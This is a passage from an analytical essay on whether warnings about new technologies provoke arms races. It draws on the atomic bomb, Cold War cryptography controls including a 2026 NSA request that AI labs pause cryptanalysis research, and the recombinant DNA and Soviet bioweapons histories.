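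Popp and colleagues think the greatest obstacle to a German bomb was that nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. Officials therefore had no sound estimate of how a bomb would work or what it would do. German physicists had much of the same training and published data as Frisch and Peierls, so the comparison supports the claim that warnings matter. But other differences could explain why Germany didn't build a bomb. In 1940 it was winning the war and seemed not to need one, and later its economy was under strain.

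Historians disagree about how much the Germans understood. Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn’s Copenhagen*, argues that they knew the basic physics, and that in 1942 the army made a good estimate of how much uranium a bomb needed. He argues that they judged a bomb too risky and expensive, and that they "lacked the fear of an Allied project that the Allies had of them". If so, whether a state pursued the bomb depended more on its fear of a rival than on its knowledge of the weapon.

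Fear may also have played some part in Germany. The physicist Werner Heisenberg later wrote that officials took an interest in nuclear research because they heard, at about the time war broke out, that the American military was funding it. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* points out that Washington had not yet allocated any money for a bomb. If Heisenberg was right, a false report of an American programme helped to start the German research that Americans then feared. But he wrote this after the war, and had an interest in presenting the German work as a response to American work.

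The Allies had some evidence that Germany was not racing. Peierls studied German scientific journals early in the war and found no sign of a crash programme. German physicists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, which suggested that they had time for other work. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, read a German paper that seemed to show the Germans were far behind, but he warned that it could be a deception. The Americans probably never studied the German journals systematically, according to Popp and colleagues.

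Better evidence came from the Alsos Mission, which the Manhattan Project's commander, General Leslie Groves, sent to Europe to investigate. By November 1944 it had concluded that Germany had no bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. Work on the American bomb continued. The project was by then enormously expensive and had great momentum, and the United States was still at war with Japan. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had already agreed in September that they might use the bomb against the Japanese. At least one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos after learning that the Germans had given up, but nearly everyone stayed.

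Einstein later said he "would have never lifted a finger" if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*.

### What the Soviets read into the silence

American secrecy helped alert the Soviet Union, then an ally, to the bomb project. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. According to Scientific Russia's profile of Flerov, he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart nuclear research and build a bomb too.

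Flerov had a personal reason to notice the silence, because no American had responded when he helped to discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. JF Ptak Science Books reproduces a passage in which Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet project, later said this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that there was an American programme.

Withholding papers had kept the carbon measurement from Germany and concealed how to build a bomb, but it also gave Flerov evidence that someone was trying to build one. Breit's committee might have avoided giving him that evidence by continuing to publish harmless papers on fission, though a reader as expert as Flerov could still have noticed what was missing.

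Flerov's letter probably did not start the Soviet programme by itself. Soviet spies had been reporting on the British and American work since shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. The Wilson Center, a research institute, credits both scientists and intelligence reports for Stalin's decision to begin a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

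In February 1941 the Soviet physicist Viktor Maslov unsuccessfully asked the defence commissar to begin military nuclear work, against the advice of leading Moscow scientists. Soviet leaders became interested only after learning that other countries were working on a bomb. This suggests that news of a rival persuaded them after a warning about the technology had failed to, although the German invasion had also changed their priorities. Even then they gave the project limited support, and Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, had to plead for more. Stalin ordered an all-out effort only in August 1945, after the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

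### Warnings on behalf of humanity

Some of the scientists who had helped to build the bomb later tried to prevent an arms race. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the world about the bomb and seek international control, but they refused. In June 1945 James Franck, Szilard and five other scientists in Chicago argued in the Franck Report that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place instead, and predicted that other nations might overcome the American lead in three or four years. A panel of senior scientists advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war, and the government went ahead with the attack. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

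The Franck Report is the warning in this case most like the AGI forecasts that call for a pause. It did not produce restraint, but it did not cause the race either, since it was secret and Stalin had the American bomb itself to react to.

After the war, officials did try to design international control. In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, published a plan for an international authority that would own or manage uranium mines, enrichment plants and large reactors. They thought inspecting national plants would not be enough, because the same plant could serve peaceful or military purposes. If the authority alone were allowed to run such plants, any plant run by a country would be an obvious violation.

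President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. The Baruch Plan added punishments that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until controls were in place. The Soviet Union instead proposed that countries first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss controls. In December 1946 a UN commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

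Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether Stalin was building a bomb. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific during the negotiations. A more generous offer might have made agreement more likely, but Stalin's crash programme was already under way and he may never have accepted foreign inspectors. Sears counted the episode as a failure to protect humanity, but it does not show that warning of a common danger made the rivalry worse.

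### The missile gap

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s, which Emery-Xu and colleagues used to illustrate the benefits of openness, was another case of American alarm about a lead that did not exist, this time a Soviet one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the alarm by boasting about his missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates of Soviet strength than the Army and Navy did. The United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead, but the build-up continued, and by 1967 it had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Because the false alarm was about a rival's progress with an existing technology, it is better evidence about the second link than about forecasts of new inventions.

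### Why AGI may be different

The early warnings about the bomb were mostly private. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, and Frisch and Peierls asked officials to keep their memorandum secret, so the case offers little evidence about what happens when forecasters warn the public. These scientists also wanted governments to start bomb research or production, whereas most people who now warn about AGI want governments to restrain its development. It is less surprising that a warning led to a crash programme when the scientists giving it wanted government action of that kind.

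A warning about the bomb was also easier to check than a warning about AGI. Frisch and Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and proposed a method for separating it, and a committee could examine both. AGI forecasters can point to trends in what AI systems do, but they have no equivalent of a critical mass. Officials may find their forecasts easier to dismiss, or may have to act on them without being able to check them.

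The bomb also depended on government money, as Leicht pointed out, and AI does not. A government that took control of AI might therefore speed it up much less than Roosevelt sped up the bomb.

Fission research also disappeared from American journals before the government had a serious bomb programme. AI companies sell their systems around the world and publish some of their research, which gives rivals more to copy but makes it easier to judge how far ahead a company is. Sudden secrecy could alarm China much as the missing articles alarmed Flerov.

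Above all, Britain was already at war with Germany when Frisch and Peierls wrote, and the United States was at war before it paid for the production plants. Officials faced an enemy likely to use any weapon it obtained, and were used to spending heavily on uncertain projects. The United States and China are rivals, but they are at peace and trade with each other, so their governments have more to lose from emergency measures and more time to find out what the other is doing.

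## What happened when cryptography was treated as a security matter?

The American government has twice treated open research on cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, as a danger to national security. The first conflict lasted from 1977 until about 2000, and the second began in 2026. The United States was at peace with its main rivals both times, so these conflicts are closer to AI's present situation than the wartime bomb project was.

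Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, perhaps by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, of Stanford University, published a way to avoid this, called public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key will unlock it. In RSA, a version that three researchers at MIT devised in 1977, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can work out the primes can find the private key. Multiplying primes is easy, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to reverse the process when the numbers are large enough, and nobody has proved that no such method exists. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) therefore warned that AI might break such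 systems by getting better at mathematics.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own. It had two reasons to fear open research. Foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, and a paper about breaking codes might alert a government whose messages the NSA was already reading. But secrecy did not reliably keep such ideas from others. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, discovered public-key cryptography a few years before Diffie, Hellman and the MIT team, who found it independently even though GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997.

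### The first conflict

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society about to hold a conference where cryptographers would speak. Without mentioning the NSA, he warned that the speakers might be breaking arms export rules, which covered technical information as well as hardware. Under those rules, giving a talk to an audience that included foreigners could count as exporting a weapon.

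MIT had offered readers of *Scientific American* a free copy of the RSA paper, but delayed the mailing while its lawyers considered the risk. Stanford's lawyers were more confident that they could defend Hellman, a professor, than his students, so he presented the students' work at the conference. The government prosecuted nobody. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that Meyer had acted alone. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to use the arms rules to stop private scientists from publishing their own ideas on cryptography.

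Meanwhile the government had turned to patent law. In April 1978 it imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai and partners in Seattle. An inventor who broke such an order could go to prison for two years. Davida's university protested, the press took up the story, and the government withdrew the order on his device within about two months. It withdrew Nicolai's in the autumn.

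Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who had become director of the NSA in the summer of 1977, then took the unusual step of arguing the agency's case in public. In a January 1979 speech, he warned that unrestricted publication could damage both the NSA's ability to read foreign messages and the security of the government's own. In securitization theory, this was a securitizing move. It came from the security agency, not from the researchers, who had published their work as mathematics and had asked for no emergency measures.

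In 1981 a committee of academics that included an NSA representative accepted only part of Inman's argument. It proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication and be free to refuse any changes the agency requested. It did not recommend compulsory review. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented because he thought even voluntary review was unnecessary and would harm research.

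The system worked quietly for a few years, and the NSA asked for few changes. But it depended on everyone's cooperation. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. Someone passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet.

Secrecy orders could also be absurd. In 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office imposed one on a method for proving identity. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, had developed the method in Israel with two colleagues. All three were Israelis, and they had already described the work in public. The order drew protests, and the government withdrew it within days, reportedly with the NSA's help.

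### Weak keys for foreigners

By the 1990s ordinary companies needed encryption for software and online payments, and the government controlled it mainly by restricting exports. Encryption software was legally a munition. Companies could sell strong encryption at home, but they could usually get quick export permission only for products with short keys. A key is a string of binary digits (bits), and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try.

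| Key length | Possible keys | What people showed by trying keys |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits, the usual export limit | About 1.1 trillion | In 1995 a French student broke a message from Netscape's export browser in about eight days |
| 56 bits, the government standard from 1977 | About 72 quadrillion | In 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a key in under three days |
| 128 bits, common in products sold in America | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | Far too many to try |

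In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls strongly while letting the police listen with legal authority. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split into halves held by two agencies. During a call the chip also transmitted data that identified it, so that investigators would know which halves to request.

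Few people wanted the chip. In a 1994 poll for *Time* and CNN, 80% of Americans opposed the plan, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose encryption keys were held by the US government. The government itself bought most of the telephones that AT&T sold with the chip. Also in 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip checked the identifying block with a code of only 16 bits. By trying up to 65,536 combinations, a user could find a false block that the chip would accept, and so use the strong encryption without letting the police listen in.

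The export rules were also hard to apply to code, which people could print or post online. In 1994 the State Department allowed exports of Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which contained the code for several ciphers, but refused to allow exports of a disk with the same code. The government spent about three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program PGP had spread abroad over the internet. It dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges.

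Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him this would require an arms export licence. Bernstein sued in 1995 with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. A federal judge ruled that computer code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999.

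### Why the controls ended

The courts never conclusively struck down the export rules in the Bernstein case, although it is often remembered as the victory that freed cryptography. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before they did. It had already moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls in 1996. In January 2000 it let companies export most strong encryption after a technical review, and largely freed published source code. The litigation probably mattered most as a threat, because officials risked a binding defeat if they kept the old rules.

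Commerce seems to have mattered more. Software companies were losing foreign customers because of controls on technology that their competitors already had. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, of which at least 167 used strong encryption. By then, more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. France, which had been stricter than the United States, had also announced that it would allow strong encryption.

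Researchers and activists made these arguments harder to ignore. They published the attacks on short keys, found the flaw in Clipper and brought the lawsuits. Their work probably would not have been enough on its own, since they had opposed the controls for two decades before the government gave way. By then an online economy had developed, and banks and shops needed encryption.

Officials relaxed the rules because treating encryption as an emergency had become expensive and visibly ineffective. Strong encryption did spread and make spying harder, as they had feared, so this was an unusual case of desecuritization in which the danger remained. The change lasted. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for a law to guarantee the government access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea within weeks.

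The NSA kept trying to defeat encryption after the public conflict ended, but it moved part of this work to where courts and companies could not easily see it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme, costing about $250 million a year, whose methods included covertly influencing the design of commercial products to make them easier to break.

### What the controls cost

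Many websites still supported the weak export ciphers in 2015, after the law that required them was gone, mostly because nobody had removed the old code. That year researchers described an attack called FREAK, in which someone who could interfere with a connection tricked the two computers into using a 512-bit RSA key left over from the export rules. (RSA needs much longer keys than the ciphers in the table, because there are faster ways to find the primes than trying them all.) Factoring such a key took hours and cost about $100 in rented computing. The researchers found that more than a third of the secure websites they scanned were vulnerable, and they demonstrated the attack on the NSA's site. They soon found two related attacks, Logjam and DROWN, which also exploited leftover export ciphers.

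A government that deliberately weakens a technology for foreigners may therefore also weaken it for its own citizens, and the weakness may last long after the policy ends. The controls also pushed work abroad. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was based in Canada and could include strong encryption that American projects could not freely export.

### The 2026 episode

AI revived the conflict. At first the AI companies published what they found. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found using one of its models. The first significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The second was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew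 Green, who thought this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis". The world was already replacing its older public-key systems with *post-quantum* ones, designed to resist the quantum computers that may one day break RSA, so new attacks could still influence which ones it adopted.

Other results stayed private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to the government since the summer. They told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

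The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to a December 3 *New York Times* report summarized in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies paused, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had. The sources said Anthropic had held off since October and Google's work had nearly stopped since November, according to the Reuters report, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

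On December 2, the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also told the operators of the most sensitive military and classified networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Its guidance asked them to find and remove several methods not approved for government use, some of which also protect ordinary websites. These networks already faced a January 1 deadline (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

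*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA was hurrying because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Data that must stay secret for ten years is therefore already at risk if someone can break the encryption five years from now.

The warning caused some of the alarm that officials had hoped to avoid. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and Google and Mozilla sped up their plans to change encryption. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to change their encryption quickly.

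In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Both would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and they did not mention a pause.

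Two days later Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much broader restrictions. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the NSA might see any significant findings first. Companies might also have to limit what their customers could do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. It judged that a clearance requirement would be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since the failed controls of the 1990s.

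### The argument against slowing research

The day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found the modern theory of cryptography, had objected to any slowdown. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure, because defenders need time to fix systems before attackers learn about a flaw. But she opposes slowing discovery, because people trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it and failed, and because no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

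Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field, but the record supports her. The British kept public-key cryptography secret, and Americans reinvented it within a few years. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within months of each other. A Chinese company with models of similar ability may be able to do the same.

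Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry figures and independent experts made similar complaints about the proposed rules. One of them, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Some foreign cryptographers also faced the prospect that the government would classify their work and forbid them to see it, much as it had briefly tried to do with Shamir's in 1987.

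OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disagreed with the critics. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such research and "who sees what when". He called encryption a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it, so his support may not extend to other kinds of AI research.

There is a reasonable case for some delay, because replacing the encryption in banks, hospitals and telephones takes years, while an attacker who knows of a weakness can use it at once. Even a temporary pause would be worthwhile if it delayed the first working attack until after most systems had changed over. That depends on how quickly foreign laboratories are catching up, which nobody outside them knows.

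### Results, forecasts and restrictions

The first two links in the claim hold fairly well for cryptography, since officials believed what they heard and worried about foreign states. The third holds in part. The government tried secrecy orders, arms rules and requests to pause, but most of these relied on existing law or on cooperation. The fourth link mostly fails. In both periods the government tried to keep knowledge from spreading, and it launched no known crash programme to develop cryptography faster and less carefully than a rival. The people who wanted to go faster were mostly academics and companies.

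A spy agency that hears alarming news about code-breaking has a strong motive to slow everyone else down, because a new attack on a code is most valuable while nobody else has it. If the attack is published, the target can switch to a better code, and if others develop it, the agency loses its advantage. A government that expected AGI to bring lasting military superiority would have less reason to settle for slowing its own companies.

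The case also provides little evidence about what happens when forecasters warn the public, because it mostly involves responses to results. Meyer's letter followed published mathematics, and the NSA's requests in 2026 followed private reports of what unreleased models had found. Pimpale published an article in September warning that AI might break encryption, but the private talks had already begun, and nothing on record suggests that the article influenced the NSA.

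However, the companies' private reports included a forecast. They told the government what the companies had found and what they thought they could do with more computing power, and the NSA acted before anyone had broken a major code. Officials took the forecast seriously, probably because it came from the people who would do the work and because the NSA's own mathematicians could examine the results behind it. AGI forecasters outside the AI companies wouldn't be doing the work and have no such results to show. Insiders who privately tell officials that their next model will automate AI research might be taken more seriously.

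The pause also covered only one use of AI, so it was not a general slowdown. The companies continued to build more capable models, which would probably be better at breaking codes as well. Outsiders can observe only what the companies do, and the NSA's own codebreakers may have worked faster on the same problems after hearing about the discoveries. The proposed first look would help them move faster.

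### Could fear of theft turn a pause into a race?

Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, according to VandeHei. Fear of theft is a reason to do less of the work, or to do it in fewer places, because China cannot steal an attack that nobody has developed. But if officials expect China to find the same weaknesses by itself, they have a reason to continue, since a pause would delay defenders with no benefit. The policy could therefore reverse if officials changed their minds about how China was likely to get the knowledge, even if they were no more or less afraid of China.

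Some people close to the work were already arguing that it should resume. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applied to cryptography, two months would be about two-thirds of it. But it may not apply, because the estimates are for AI models in general. A Chinese laboratory might be further behind on this kind of mathematics, or might already have made the same discoveries without disclosing them.

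The December 2 announcement could also encourage a rival to hurry. The government and the companies withheld the methods but confirmed that the weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. A mathematician in Beijing now knows the search is worthwhile, much as Georgy Flerov inferred an American bomb project from the papers missing from the journals. The companies could hardly have avoided revealing this much, because they had to give people a reason to replace their encryption.

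If the NSA did decide that China was close, the proposed clearances would give it a convenient way to resume. A small, cleared team could look for new attacks in secret and give the NSA the results first. Such a team would combine state control with competition against a rival, which is the outcome critics of AGI warnings fear, though on a much smaller scale. None of the reports shows that the NSA intends this.

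A race to break today's codes would have a limit. Once governments and companies have switched to post-quantum encryption, weaknesses in today's codes will be useful mainly for reading old stored messages. Officials who have openly urged speed have mostly urged it for this switch, which protects everyone who makes it, including China. A government worried about a rival's AGI has no comparable protection to adopt.

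## What happened when biotechnology was treated as a security matter?

In the disputes over cryptography, a security agency raised the alarm and most researchers resisted it. In genetic engineering, the researchers raised it themselves.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA). Some feared that a laboratory might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of scientists at MIT, and they wrote an open letter asking colleagues to postpone this research until an international conference could assess the hazards. *Science* printed the letter in July. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but they all observed the moratorium, which it calls the first in the history of science.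 By contrast, the physicists who withheld papers on fission in 1940 had continued their experiments.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They decided that most experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and that a few should wait. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the conference led the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, to issue guidelines in 1976. A university that ignored them could lose its federal grants. The feared accidents did not happen, and NIH began to relax the rules within a few years.

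The warning also had effects the scientists disliked. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months, and members of Congress proposed laws to regulate it, though none passed. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes Berg as reluctant to say whether he regretted speaking out.

Security agencies played almost no part. Berg and his colleagues were worried about accidents, so there was no enemy to beat, and the conference organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. In Corry's terms, they described a risk rather than a threat. Researchers also gave up far less by pausing than AI companies would. A laboratory that stopped for some months might lose credit for a discovery, but the biotechnology industry barely existed. Genentech, one of its first companies, opened in 1976.

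### The Soviet programme

In July 1969, Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on November 25 that year. The United States and the Soviet Union later negotiated the final text of the treaty, and removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975.

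Leitenberg (2014) found in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme dated from 1928 and grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. Leitenberg's 2012 history with Raymond Zilinskas, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, puts its staff at 65,000.

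Biologists pushed for the expansion, largely for reasons of their own. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and until 1964 Soviet biologists could not openly teach or practise it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers, wanted to catch up with the West. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Ovchinnikov and other scientists pursued this goal by "playing the military card".

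In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum arguing that national defence required applying the new biotechnology to weapons. Vladimir Pasechnik, a weapons scientist who later defected, said Ovchinnikov had modelled it on a physicist's earlier appeal to Stalin for a nuclear programme, though Pasechnik had only heard about the memorandum from friends. In a possibly apocryphal story, Ovchinnikov said that officials would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Several scientists who knew him said he had no interest in weapons and wanted political power and money for the research he favoured.

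General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, also needed a new argument for it. The programme had stagnated, and some officers saw no use for biological weapons now that the country had so many nuclear ones. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov persuaded them by saying that the Americans were applying genetic engineering to weapons.

In his appeal, Ovchinnikov made a promise about a technology, warned about a rival and asked for money. OpenAI did the same in 2017, when it told American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project".

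### What Soviet leaders believed about the Americans

The United States had stopped developing biological weapons, but many people in the Soviet programme heard that it had not. In briefings, the KGB told weapons scientists that the Soviet Union had to develop them because the United States still was. Some scientists found these briefings crude. When the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the tour was superficial.

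Soviet officials also judged the Americans by Soviet habits. In 1970 a US Army journal published an article about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea. Zilinskas adds that Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money for the projects they wanted. The heads of the Soviet intelligence agencies probably knew that the American programme had ended, but they may not have told anyone else.

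Much of this is inference, because the Soviet records of the decision remain closed and the scientists who have talked about the programme were not cleared to know how their leaders made it. A presentation from a University of Maryland research centre, CISSM (2013), gives a less sympathetic explanation, suggesting that Soviet leaders saw the end of the American programme as a chance to gain an advantage. If so, in the two-state game they valued racing alone more than mutual restraint, and reassurance about the Americans would not have helped, though inspections or some other way of making cheating less attractive could have.

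The United States made the misunderstanding worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army used double agents to feed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they added the claim that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. Wellerstein (2012) points out in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* that disinformation is hard to withdraw, since nobody would believe a message saying that the earlier intelligence was invented.

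Historians are unsure how much the deception mattered. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their history that it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He had found no mention of it in Central Committee documents, and none of the officials and scientists he interviewed had heard of it. Both judgements could be right, because the deception could have enlarged the anthrax work without causing the whole programme. But the documents date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, so the lack of any mention in them is weak evidence that the deception had no effect on it.

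### What the United States did when it found out

Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. On May 14, 1990, the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow, according to the National Security Archive. Over the next 14 months, American and British officials quietly raised the matter with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and his foreign minister as many as 15 times. They kept it quiet partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev. He denied that the programme existed, though Soviet documents show that he knew about it. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

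The United States had learned that its main rival had spent almost twenty years secretly building biological weapons that both countries had promised to give up. This was much better evidence of a race than anyone had about Germany in 1942. Yet the United States did not restart its own offensive programme. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, its military had seen little use for biological ones, and the Soviet Union was collapsing. Fear of a rival had led the Soviet Union to race, but it did not lead the United States to do so, even though the American fear was justified.

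American officials worried instead that Soviet weapons or expertise might reach terrorists or hostile governments. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The same year, authorities arrested an American microbiologist who had bought plague bacteria by mail after misrepresenting his reasons. In 1996 Congress responded to the plague case by requiring the government to regulate transfers of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as *select agents*.

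President Clinton also read *The Cobra Event*, a 1997 novel by Richard Preston about a terrorist with an engineered virus. The novel led Clinton to call a White House meeting with scientists and Cabinet members in April 1998, according to the scholar Martha Crenshaw, whom Time quotes. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) complained that the government was about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an exaggerated response to a work of fiction.

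Clinton gave a fuller explanation in a January 1999 interview (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad*, 1999). He said the novel had interested him, partly because its sources seemed credible, but he also mentioned the Tokyo attack, the size of the Soviet programme and advice from scientists. He thought it "highly likely" that a terrorist group would use or threaten to use a chemical or biological weapon within the next few years. He hoped his warning would help prevent an attack, and said he would be "the happiest man on Earth" if critics could say in 20 years that he had exaggerated and nothing had happened.

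The novel probably made the danger more vivid to Clinton, who was already worried. This matters for scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which also use a story to make a forecast feel real. But Clinton had experts who could check the novel's claims, and he chose a mainly defensive policy of vaccine stockpiles, research and better preparation in hospitals and cities.

### The anthrax letters and the growth of biodefence

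In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and two senators. Five people died. The letters came just after the September 11 attacks and used Islamist slogans, so many people suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq.

Federal spending on defence against biological weapons rose from $1.3 billion in the 2001 fiscal year to $5.0 billion in 2002, and peaked at $9.5 billion in 2005, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense*. The 2005 figure included about $2.5 billion for a ten-year programme to buy vaccines and drugs. Spending then settled between $6 billion and $7 billion a year. Less than 2% of the money went to preventing countries and terrorists from getting such weapons.

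About $1.9 billion went to building or improving at least 20 high-containment laboratories for studying dangerous pathogens. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, knew of five American laboratories at the highest safety level that dated from 2000 or earlier, and by 2007 it had counted ten more. At the level below, 1,362 laboratories had registered with the government by 2008, but no agency was responsible for safety in all of them, according to The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight*.

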